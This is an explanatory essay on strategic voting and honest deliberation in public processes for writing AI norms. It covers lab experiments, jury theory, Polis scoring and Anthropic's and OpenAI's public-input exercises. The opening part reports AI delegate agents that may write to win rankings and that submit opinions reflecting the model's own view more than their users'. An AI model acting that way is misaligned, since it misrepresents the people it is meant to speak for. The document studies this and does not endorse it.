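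An agent that both writes and ranks statements might write to win rather than to represent its user. Low and colleagues expected this to put the platform at some disadvantage, so they compared its statements with those from nine other methods. Two language models rated the platform's method the most representative of the ten. This is reassuring about the statements, but it doesn't show that each ranking matched what the user wanted.

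Many of the opinions that agents submit may not reflect their users' views. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, though nearly all the agents had a substantial record of their users' views. Low and colleagues suspect that these opinions partly reflected the model's own view of the topic. Users rarely corrected this. Only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents ever revised one. The platform also places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider, so part of a ranking may reflect nobody's judgement.

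A delegate's ballot can thus be false without being strategic. Shared errors also undermine the reassuring results about large electorates, because those results assume that people vote independently. If a million people delegate to a few models that are all biased in the same direction, the delegates may vote like a bloc that nobody organised, and 1,000 votes out of a million can change a close result.

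Users may also try to gain influence through the instructions they give their agents. Anthis and colleagues tested this in 5,947 simulated discussions, in which agents for imaginary people divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. They varied the agents' instructions at random and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. People had more influence if their agent was told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferred figures. They also had more influence if their agent spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference.

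Agents that exaggerated their figures gained more than agents that gave no figures, but less than agents that stated their real preferences. This is surprising if the final budget is roughly an average of the demands, since exaggerating usually moves an average closer to what the exaggerator wants. Perhaps the model that drafted the budget gave extreme figures less weight, or some exaggerated demands pulled the budget past what the person wanted.

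Asking for a stubborn agent raises the same problem as casting a strategic ballot, even though it isn't lying, because the best instruction may depend on what other people tell their agents. The experiment assigned the instructions at random, so it can't show what would happen if everyone asked for a stubborn agent. In a separate study, Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try the process themselves. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, 7.6 when they took part directly and 6.1 when a single AI system wrote the policy from their input. Yet 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

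## Experiments on whether people vote and deliberate honestly about rules

Simulated voters follow their programming, so only studies of real people can show whether voters cast false ballots when they could gain by it. Election results alone can't show this, because researchers can't observe voters' true preferences. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites a proof that any set of votes from a single election is consistent with honest voting under some set of preferences. It also notes that survey estimates of strategic voting can differ by a factor of seven, depending on the survey's design. Better evidence comes from elections with unusual features and from laboratory experiments, where researchers can use payments to control which results participants prefer.

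### Willingness and occasion

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these voted for someone other than their favourite. They call a voter strategic if the voter chooses as though their own ballot will decide the result, so a strategic voter still votes for a favourite who has a good chance of winning. The larger estimate therefore includes everyone who would vote for someone else if they had a reason to, not only those who did.

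Kawai and Watanabe explain the method in an earlier version of the paper (2010). They used the 2005 election to the House of Representatives, in which 300 districts each elected one member by plurality, and kept 175 districts with three or four candidates from the main parties. Two equally liberal towns, one in a liberal district and the other in a conservative one, should vote alike if everyone votes sincerely. If the town in the conservative district gives more votes to a centrist, some of its liberals have probably abandoned a candidate they thought would lose. The estimates are ranges because the same election results fit several combinations of preferences and beliefs. They rest on strong assumptions, for instance that everyone in a district agrees on which candidates might tie.

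(The working paper's own estimates were 75.3% to 80.3% for strategic voters and 2.4% to 5.5% for votes against one's favourite. Its abstract words the smaller figure as a share of strategic voters, as the published abstract does, but its text gives it as a share of all voters. Either way it is small.)

Most Japanese voters probably had no reason to vote strategically. In the 158 districts with three candidates, the third-placed candidate trailed the second by 30 percentage points on average, so most people's favourite was presumably one of the top two. The few insincere votes still mattered because many districts were close. By the working paper's estimates, one party would have gained between 17 and 40 of the 175 seats if everyone had voted sincerely.

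An organiser who expects few strategic ballots because elections produce few could therefore be badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 people vote by plurality on three versions of a principle, and three-quarters of them would abandon a version that can't win. About 30 people will cast strategic ballots if 40 like the hopeless version best, but about 150 will if 200 like it best, even though the share of people willing to vote strategically is the same. A longer list of options could raise the number further by splitting support until most people's favourite is hopeless. *From strategic voters to strategic options* (2026) criticises research on plurality elections for concentrating on voters with three options, partly because strategically minded voters may prefer a candidate outside the three leading contenders.

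German elections show more directly what voters want, because each person casts two votes at once. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its number of seats in parliament, so nearly everyone does best to vote for the party they prefer. The candidate vote elects a local member by plurality, which gives supporters of a candidate who has no chance of winning a reason to vote for someone else. Spenkuch compared the two votes in the 2005 and 2009 federal elections, using results from individual polling precincts, of which Germany had almost 89,000.

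If everyone voted sincerely, each extra list vote for a party should bring its local candidate about one extra vote. The estimated gain was 0.99 votes for candidates who finished first or second, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for candidates with no real chance. Spenkuch concluded that about 35% of voters abandon a favourite who can't win, and that about one district in ten would have elected someone else if none of them had done so.

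This is well below the Japanese estimate. Different countries and methods may explain some of the gap, but the German data also raise doubts about whether there is a fixed share of strategic voters to measure. People were about three times as likely to abandon a favourite with no real chance of winning if a party allied with their own still had a chance in the district. A voter who cared only about the result should also be willing to switch to the less bad of two parties they dislike. Spenkuch later found, in *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018), that the main features of the German data could not be explained by either the theory that people vote to change the result or the theory that they vote to express support. He concluded that voters don't divide neatly into sincere and strategic types.

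In 2005 a candidate's death forced one German district to vote after all the others, when its voters already knew the results elsewhere. Because of a flaw in the electoral system, a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes. Spenkuch's analysis in *Please don't vote for me* implies that at least 9% of voters acted strategically. Voters rarely have such good information, but the last people to vote in an online poll with a running tally have something similar.

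### Four voting rules in the laboratory

The most useful laboratory comparison of voting rules is *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010), because it records what the same kinds of people did under each rule. The experiment had 23 sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal with 734 participants, mostly students, in groups of 21 or about 63. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant drew a position on the same line and earned 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus the distance between their position and the winner's. Participants knew how the positions were spread but could not communicate. Each group held four elections in a row under each rule and saw the scores after every election.

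All participants voted under plurality and a two-round system, in which the top two candidates go on to a runoff. Some groups also used approval voting or instant-runoff voting. The researchers checked how often each theory of voting correctly predicted people's choices, counting only cases in which the theory made a single prediction.

| Voting rule | Share of elections won by the centrist | Best description of the votes |
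|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 49% | Strategic voting, correct for 87% of votes by the fourth election |
| Two rounds | 54% | Voting for one's favourite among the top three, correct for 76% by the fourth election |
| Approval | 79% | Strategic voting, correct for 87% of approvals |
| Instant runoff | 0% | Sincere voting, correct for about 90% of the pairs of candidates on each ballot |

Under plurality, people learned to vote strategically. Sincere voting explained 69% of their choices in the first election and only 45% in the fourth. When a participant's sincere vote differed from their strategic one, they cast the strategic one in 499 of 642 cases (78%), compared with 56 of 147 cases (38%) in the first round of two-round elections.

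Much of the difference comes from voters a little to one side of the centre. A participant at position 7 earned 19 euros if the candidate at 6 won, 17 if the centrist won and 13 if the candidate at 14 won. The centrist would beat either rival in a runoff, while a runoff between the other two would be a coin toss, worth 16 euros on average. This participant should therefore secure 17 euros by voting for the centrist in the first round. Among voters to one side of the centre whose sincere and strategic votes differed, only 19% cast the strategic vote. In the runoff, where the best choice is obvious, 94% of votes were correct, so the voters weren't being careless.

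Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically if the reasoning is simple enough. Abandoning a hopeless candidate is easier than working out who should face whom in a runoff, and they describe voting strategically under the instant-runoff rule as "a mathematical puzzle". Instant-runoff voting was also hard for neural networks with limited information to manipulate. An organiser might prefer it for this reason, but the protection is weaker if voters can ask an AI model for advice.

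The honest ballots under instant-runoff voting didn't lead to a good compromise either. The centrist would have beaten every other candidate head to head, but never won, because too few people ranked the centrist first. Approval voting elected the centrist most often. People did vote strategically under it, but mostly by choosing how many candidates to approve. They approved one candidate but not another they liked better in only 1.5% of the possible pairs. Approval voting therefore did very well here at producing ballots that don't misstate voters' order of preference, and it didn't depend on voters being confused.

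The first plurality election, in which 69% of choices were sincere, may be the better guide to public votes on a constitution, because most of them would not repeat the same question four times in an hour. But a campaign with opinion polls could teach voters as much as the repeated elections did. The researchers also gave participants clear preferences by paying them. Someone who strongly prefers one wording of a principle but hardly distinguishes between the others has much less reason to think about strategy.

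Some voters will not understand a principle at all, and this can also lead them to vote strategically. *Voting in the Dark* (2025) reports three studies of less prominent races on a US ballot. Uninformed people could abstain and leave the decision to those who knew more, but they tended to guess instead if they believed that informed elites did not share their preferences. The pattern was more consistent among Trump voters than among Harris voters. In a vote on a technical principle, such as how a model should treat instructions hidden in a web page, the number of blank answers may depend on how far the public trusts AI experts.

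### Why the voting rule affects what people say

A majority vote between two options is strategyproof only if voters already know which option they prefer, and often they don't. For example, whether a model should give exact doses depends partly on how many patients have misused such answers, and panel members may know different things about that. They then have information to share before the vote, and may have a reason to lie about it.

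Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) show in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that the incentive to lie depends on the voting rule. Their working version (2005) gives an example with a jury of three. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points to the correct verdict with probability p, where p is more than a half. Before the vote, all three announce at the same time what their evidence showed, and nobody can check whether the others are telling the truth.

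The jurors differ in how much proof they want. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while a strict juror wants to convict if at least one does. Each juror is cautious with probability q, and no juror knows which kind the others are.

If a three-person jury must be unanimous to convict and the other two jurors will be honest, a strict juror whose own evidence points to innocence should lie and announce evidence of guilt. The lie changes the result only if both of the others hold evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. The truth would lead that cautious juror to acquit, but the lie makes all the evidence appear to point to guilt, so all three convict, as the strict juror wants. If the other two announce evidence of innocence, she wants an acquittal and can force one with her own vote, so the lie can never hurt her.

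The same lie is risky if two votes are enough to convict. It still helps if the other two jurors are cautious and both hold evidence of guilt. But if they are strict and both hold evidence of innocence, her false announcement persuades them even though it is the only sign of guilt. They convict a defendant whom all three would have acquitted on the real evidence, and her vote alone can't stop them. If p is 0.8 and jurors are equally likely to be cautious or strict, her chances are as follows.

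| Votes needed to convict | Chance that the lie helps her | Chance that it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12% | 0% |
| Two | 4% | 13% |

More generally, under majority rule she does best to tell the truth if

((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

With p at 0.8, this holds as long as q is no more than about 0.64. A cautious juror who holds evidence of guilt has the opposite temptation, to hide it, but does best to be honest if q is at least about 0.36. Between these limits, every juror does best to be honest as long as the others are honest too. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy, though, because whether it is best depends on what the others do.

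Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that the problem with unanimity extends well beyond juries of three. Under unanimity, members can be expected to share all their information only if it is common knowledge that they always have the same preferences over the two options. If complete honesty is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other voting rule, but it can be possible under majority rule without being possible under unanimity.

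This is an argument against letting each member of a panel veto changes to an AI constitution. Suppose a model refuses medical questions and the panel must agree unanimously before it may answer them. A member who favours full answers loses nothing by hiding a report that a patient was harmed, because the member can still veto the change if the other members' information turns out to be alarming. A very high amendment threshold protects a text against shifting majorities, but requiring unanimity also makes the discussion before the vote less reliable.

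The theory also implies that being open about biases can make people less honest. In the example, majority rule encourages honesty because the strict juror doesn't know whether the people she misleads share her standards. Austen-Smith and Feddersen discuss an earlier result by Peter Coughlan, which shows that no voting rule could guarantee complete honesty if jurors differed and everyone knew who was strict and who was cautious. They conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a discussion works against sharing information. Organisers of a public panel usually have good reasons to ask for such declarations, for example to expose members with ties to an AI company, so they may have to accept some loss of candour.

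### How honestly people talk before a vote

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in the laboratory. Members had common interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different results, roughly as theory predicts. When members could talk freely before voting, these differences shrank significantly and groups made better decisions under all three rules. Unanimity therefore harmed decisions much less than Austen-Smith and Feddersen's argument would suggest.

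This result is consistent with the theory, which shows that people have an incentive to lie but not that they will. Free conversation also differs from a single announcement, because a liar may have to answer questions and keep a story straight. Many people also dislike lying even when it would benefit them. But the experiment suggests that organisers should worry more about whether people have a proper chance to talk than about the exact majority a decision requires.

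*Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* describes a harder test of honesty. Members knew that their preferences differed, and each could send only one message before the vote. Coughlan's result rules out complete honesty in this setting, but the researchers still found little lying overall. Most participants consistently told the truth and then voted with the majority of the messages. A sophisticated minority consistently lied and used the best rule for deciding how to vote.

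A low average rate of lying can therefore be misleading. If one in ten panel members lies whenever it helps them, and the rest believe what they hear, the liars may have far more influence than their share of the panel warrants. Strategic lying also may not stay rare. Participants in these experiments had to work out for themselves which lie would help them, whereas panel members who prepare with an AI model could ask it what to say. It is unclear whether people would tell such a lie once they knew of it, because the honest majority may have been honest on principle or may not have seen the opportunity.

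### Deliberative polls and a common scale

Discussion might also make honest voting safer by changing what people want, if it brings their preferences closer to single-peaked. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether it does in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey a representative sample of the population before and after its members learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups (Revel and Pénigaud, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, 2025). The options are fixed in advance.

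List and his co-authors measured how near a group was to single-peaked preferences by looking for the ordering of the options that fits the most people. Suppose that 100 people rank refusal, cautions and full answers. With three options, a ranking is single-peaked along an ordering unless it puts the middle option last. If 40 people rank refusal last, 35 rank full answers last and 25 rank cautions last, the best ordering has cautions in the middle and fits 75 people. If ten of those 25 change their minds about cautions during the discussion, it fits 85. (With three options the figure can never be below two-thirds, since at least one option is the last choice of no more than a third of the group.)

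If the organiser applies the median rule to the best-fitting ordering, this measure gives the share of people who can safely report their favourite, because nobody with single-peaked preferences can gain by misreporting under that rule. In the example, discussion would raise that share from 75% to 85%.

The study found that preferences moved closer to single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the substance didn't generally increase, so the shift wasn't just a side effect of people coming to agree. The result is encouraging at least for the parts of an AI constitution that people have hardly thought about, such as how a model should behave when two users give it conflicting instructions. But because the study compared the same people before and after, it can't separate the effect of discussion from that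 of the briefing materials.

According to PoliSciData's summary of computer simulations, rational deliberation tends to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, in which a person may have several adjacent options tied as favourites. But if participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation can produce inconsistent group preferences, such as majority cycles. An organiser therefore can't assume that discussion among committed campaigners will have the same effect as discussion among people chosen by lot.

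Deliberative polls have given participants little reason to misstate their views. Participants answer a questionnaire, and the organisers publish how opinion changed, but usually nobody is obliged to act on the result. A participant who wanted to influence the public debate might exaggerate, but the answers don't decide a rule that participants will have to live under. The polls also don't show what participants would do if they were asked to agree on the scale itself, knowing that a vote would follow.

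### Discussion with an AI mediator

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that deliberative polls need trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants, so even well-funded ones reach only a few hundred people. Language models could do some of the facilitators' work much more cheaply.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The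 system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which Habermolt also uses, and showed the group the winners. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The machine did well as a mediator, but the experiment didn't test whether people would be honest with it. The winning statement had no consequences outside the experiment, so someone who exaggerated an opinion could gain only a statement they liked better.

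A binding version would be different because the written opinions would work like ballots. Suppose a group is choosing a principle on medical advice, and one member would be happy with cautions but slightly prefers full answers. If the member writes that anything short of full answers insults adults, the model will probably predict that they would rank every cautious statement near the bottom, which could change the result of a close count. The member never sees the predicted ranking, so they can't be sure the exaggeration will work. It might also backfire, as some exaggerated demands seem to have done when Anthis and colleagues simulated discussions between AI agents.

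Revel and Pénigaud oppose using such systems to make binding decisions. They argue that a people has no definite collective will for a machine to discover, only reasonable interpretations of it, which should guide public debate and remain open to challenge. Their objection does not concern strategic behaviour. Enríquez and colleagues also want language models kept separate from formal decisions. They list four kinds of obstacle to good online discussion: limits on how people process information, social hostility, platform design and the incentives of the companies that run the platforms. They leave out deliberate misstatement by participants, which is reasonable for a system that only informs debate, but a developer that wanted to let a mediated discussion write part of a constitution would have to add it.

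More recent experiments haven't filled the gap. Anthis and colleagues had no independent record of what participants in their budget exercise wanted, so they couldn't check whether anyone had exaggerated. Van der Straeten and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving participants a financial reason to prefer particular results.

### Choosing rules that bind the chooser

In the experiments described so far, participants chose candidates, verdicts or statements. In a few others, people were asked to choose rules for a machine that would affect them. These experiments mostly test whether people choose based on their own interests or on their view of what is right.

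The experiments closest to writing an AI constitution are in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group in which some members were much better placed than others. In one version, they played a tree-harvesting game in which some players' fields held many more trees than others'. The assistant could either help whoever was worst off or raise the group's total as much as possible. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, while others chose without knowing it, behind a "veil of ignorance". Their choices affected what they were paid.

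People behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew their position. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this choice. They were more likely to mention fairness when explaining it, and more likely to stick with it after they learned their position and could gain by choosing differently. Their persistence is relevant to how long a constitution chosen behind a veil would last.

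The result also differs from Harsanyi's test, under which people with no particular fear of risk should choose the principle with the highest total. The veil evidently affects people's choices in some way beyond making them calculate their expected share.

But each person in the experiment chose alone instead of voting, so they didn't have to guess what others would do and couldn't gain by misreporting their preferences. The experiment shows that a veil can change people's preferences about an AI system, but it did not test whether they would report those preferences honestly when competing with other voters.

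In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people can approve of a rule without wanting to live under it. They surveyed 1,928 people online in six studies about self-driving cars that might have to choose between killing their passengers and killing pedestrians. In one study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to buy cars that would make this sacrifice, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

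A binding vote may not close this gap. Someone who buys a self-sacrificing car alone takes on a risk for the benefit of strangers, and participants disapproved even of a law that would make the strangers take the same risk in return. In the study that asked about it, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. People may therefore call a norm right in a survey about an AI model and still vote against it when it would apply to their own conversations, or vote for it and then move to another model. The questions were hypothetical, though, and concerned a very rare kind of accident.

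The size of the electorate could affect which preferences people act on. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009), Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni had participants vote between an option that served the voters' own interests and one that was ethically better, and varied the chance that a single vote would decide the result. Participants chose the ethical option more often when their votes were less likely to decide the result, as the theory of expressive voting predicts.

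In a later survey of the experiments, *Expressive Voting* (2016), Tyran and Wagner judged the evidence for the theory mixed. *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy* reports an experiment in which participants voted between an equal but inefficient distribution of income and an unequal but efficient one. Participants with left-wing views behaved as the theory predicts, but those with pro-capitalist views didn't. Those without strong ideological views were more likely than others to abstain, especially in large electorates. Field studies also disagree. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager cite some that suggest people vote to affect the result and others that suggest they vote to express their views.

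If the abstention result carries over to votes on AI norms, a mass vote could over-represent people with strong opinions about technology, because others would not vote. A small panel with compulsory attendance would avoid this, but its members would be more tempted to vote strategically or in their own interests. None of the experiments is strong enough to show which effect would be larger.

None of these experiments asked people to choose among three or more norms for a model they actually use, with the developer bound to follow the result. Van der Straeten and colleagues offered several options and real payments, but the candidates were points on a line. Weidinger and colleagues used an AI assistant and real payments, but held no vote. The Habermas Machine study used participants' real political opinions, but had no stakes. An ordinary chatbot user might be more honest than a student in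 a laboratory, because they feel the norms matter, or less honest, because they have months to plan and a campaign telling them which insincere ballot to cast.

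## The record of public processes, for AI systems and online platforms

Organisers of public processes usually publish who took part, what people could choose, how staff turned the answers into a result, and whether the result was binding. These details describe the game form well enough to show where a strategic ballot could have worked, although researchers can't control participants' preferences as they can in laboratory experiments.

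### Anthropic's 2023 exercise

Anthropic ran its exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that works on public input into technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in pilots without this filter had been confused and gone off topic. The filter probably improved the proposals, but it also excluded people who hadn't been following AI and may want different things from a chatbot. Because participants were recruited by invitation, no campaign could send its supporters.

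Participants voted agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them from Anthropic's own constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* says the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. This is a reasonable argument about votes, but the seeds may also have influenced what early participants thought to propose.

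The public submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. (The paper gives an average of 34, which doesn't fit its other figures.) CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. Many of the others were duplicates or nonsense, but some removals required judgement. According to Anthropic's account of *Collective Constitutional AI*, one removed statement was that AI should be kept from people with criminal records. That is more a view about who may use a model than about how the model should behave, so the removal is defensible. But a moderator who cared about the result could use the same power to remove a popular statement that competed with a principle they favoured.

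A typical participant voted on 38 of the 275 statements, about one in seven, and statements received at most 139 votes on average. Each vote therefore counted roughly seven times as much as it would have if everyone had voted on everything. But participants couldn't choose which statements they saw, which made strategic voting hard to plan.

### How Polis scores a statement

Anthropic and CIP selected statements by a Polis measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups, then gives each statement this score:

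score = the product, over all opinion groups, of (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

Both counts cover one group's votes on one statement. Each factor estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees, and the added 1 and 2 make the estimate ½ when nobody has voted. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the product as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, because a statement scores well only if every group tends to agree with it.

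The protection gives members of small groups more influence. Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100, everyone votes, and 80% of each group agrees. The score is 721/902 × 81/102, or about 0.635. If one person in the large group switches from disagree to agree, the score rises by about 0.0009. The same switch in the small group raises it by about 0.0078, roughly nine times as much.

A united small group can also block a statement. If all 900 people in the larger group agree and all 100 in the smaller group disagree, the score is below 0.01 despite 90% support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this as intended, and warns that scores can vary significantly with how the groups are drawn.

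In Polis, the votes define the groups. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into two to five groups. A vote on one statement can therefore change how much the voter's other votes count. If the groups and the passing score were fixed in advance, the process would be a form of voting by committees, and people with separable preferences could safely vote honestly.

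Suppose a statement needs a score of 0.723 to pass. In the large group 861 of 900 people agree with it, and in the small group 76 of 100 do. Its score is 0.721, so it fails. One supporter in the large group is close to the border between the groups on the map, and votes falsely on a few other statements to land in the small group. If everyone else stays where they are, 860 of 899 people now agree in the large group and 77 of 101 in the small one. The score rises to 0.724 and the statement passes.

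The false votes might harm other statements that this voter likes, and the voter needs a good idea of where the border is. Organisers can make the border easier to find by turning on an optional Polis display that shows participants the map and the groups during voting. In an open consultation, a hundred campaigners could also agree to vote the same unusual way on many statements so that Polis gives them a group of their own, which would let them block almost any statement.

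Early votes also affect how many people see a statement. Polis shows statements in a partly random order, and is more likely to show those with a high estimated rate of agreement. If the first five people all agree with a statement, the estimate is 6/7, and if they all disagree, it is 1/7. Polis squares this estimate when it weights statements for selection, so five early agreements give a statement 36 times the weight that five early disagreements would, other things being equal. A participant who mildly likes a new statement but prefers a rival could disagree with it early so that fewer people see it.

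In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis for relying on a single division of participants into groups, which can miss other important disagreements. One of their alternatives scores a statement by how much the people who approve of it disagree with each other about the other statements. In experiments on data from French presidential elections and Polis, their measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own.

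This alternative can also reward dishonest voting. Suppose there are only two statements, x and y. Four people approve of x, and one of them also approves of y, so three of the six pairs of x's supporters disagree about y. If a second supporter of x falsely approves of y, four pairs disagree, and the score of x rises by a third. One false vote would have a much smaller effect with hundreds of statements, but the incentive is the same as in Polis, because supporters can gain by pretending to disagree whenever a score gives extra credit for support from people who otherwise disagree.

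An organiser can remove this incentive by fixing the groups beforehand, for example by age or nationality. People then can't change their group by voting, although they might lie about their age. Remesh, another online platform, typically fixes groups this way, and scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. The drawback, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) points out, is that this group alone determines the score, however small it is.

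### The resulting text and model

To decide how many public statements to accept, Anthropic and CIP counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. With the two opinion groups in this exercise, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both, or unanimity in one and 72% in the other.

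Like any cap on places, the limit of 95 gave voters a reason to hide mild support. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off for a few votes to decide whether they were included. But a participant would have needed to know both the scores and the cut-off to exploit this.

The exercise produced little disagreement. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points (for example, 87.5% agreeing and 12.5% disagreeing). Most of the statements that divided people missed the cut-off, including one that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The method therefore left the developer to settle this question, and voters would have had the most reason to be strategic on questions like this.

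The organisers then combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. Anthropic wasn't sure that removing duplicates was right, since keeping them might have represented majority opinion better. Removing them also meant that people couldn't give an idea more weight in training by submitting it several times in different words, an advantage the organisers don't mention.

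Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by the company. They scored nearly the same on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially on disability. It also answered some questions that the other model refused, such as whether the moon landing was faked. On harmlessness, human raters favoured the company's version by 22 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. According to the paper, this difference was only just statistically significant. In its shorter account, Anthropic reports no significant difference.

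The evaluations didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. Anthropic trained both models on the same questions and later thought this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the questions. A participant who cared about the model's behaviour would therefore have struggled to predict what difference a single vote might make. The result of the vote didn't bind Anthropic, and the models were only for research.

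### OpenAI's rankings of answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise in which over 1,000 people judged answers rather than principles. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choices and scored a list of criteria. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, so participants couldn't raise a subject or add a compromise to the answers they ranked, though they could write their own criteria.

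To compare people's rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. The two disagreed most about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may slightly overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. The ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which may sometimes have led it to agree with people regardless of the Spec.

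OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the public. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for instance that people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally.

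OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Some adopted changes only clarified the wording, while others changed a principle. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. The reviewers also weighed risks that participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation or targeted political persuasion. Participants had also judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Such risks are good reasons not to follow a ranking mechanically, but weighing them meant that the staff decided the outcome.

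A participant could still have tried to influence the staff. OpenAI focused on the largest gaps between the public's views and the Spec, so someone who wanted looser rules on political content might have ranked a moderately cautious answer last, below one they thought was worse, to make the gap look wider. They would also have had to give a false reason for the ranking, since OpenAI checked the reasons too.

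OpenAI seems to have published only one later round, a follow-up study of the same data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria, such as whether an answer should give both sides of an argument, that participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They then recruited 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time.

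People could easily exaggerate these ratings if the ratings had consequences. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues shortlisted up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. Suppose 16 people rate every criterion, and the fourth-placed criterion averages 6.0 and the fifth 5.8. A person whose honest rating of the fifth is 6 can report 10 instead, which raises its average to 6.05 and puts it on the list.

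The fuller version of the data is even more open to exaggeration. It weights a criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant adds a criterion, only that participant rates it, and a rating of 10 gives it as much weight as a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average. This does little harm in a research dataset meant to preserve a wide range of views, but it would be a poor counting rule for a binding vote.

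### Advisory votes and the motive to exaggerate

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported testing for strategic ballots in its exercise, and no other AI developer appears to have published such a test. The low level of conflict in Anthropic's exercise and the high agreement with the Spec in OpenAI's don't show whether participants voted sincerely, because the organisers had no separate record of what participants wanted.

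There are better reasons to think that strategic ballots were rare. If a company follows the public's answer one time in ten, changing that answer is worth a tenth as much to a participant as it would be if the company always followed it, but working out a strategic ballot takes just as long. Participants in both exercises also knew little about how others had answered and couldn't predict what staff would do with the results.

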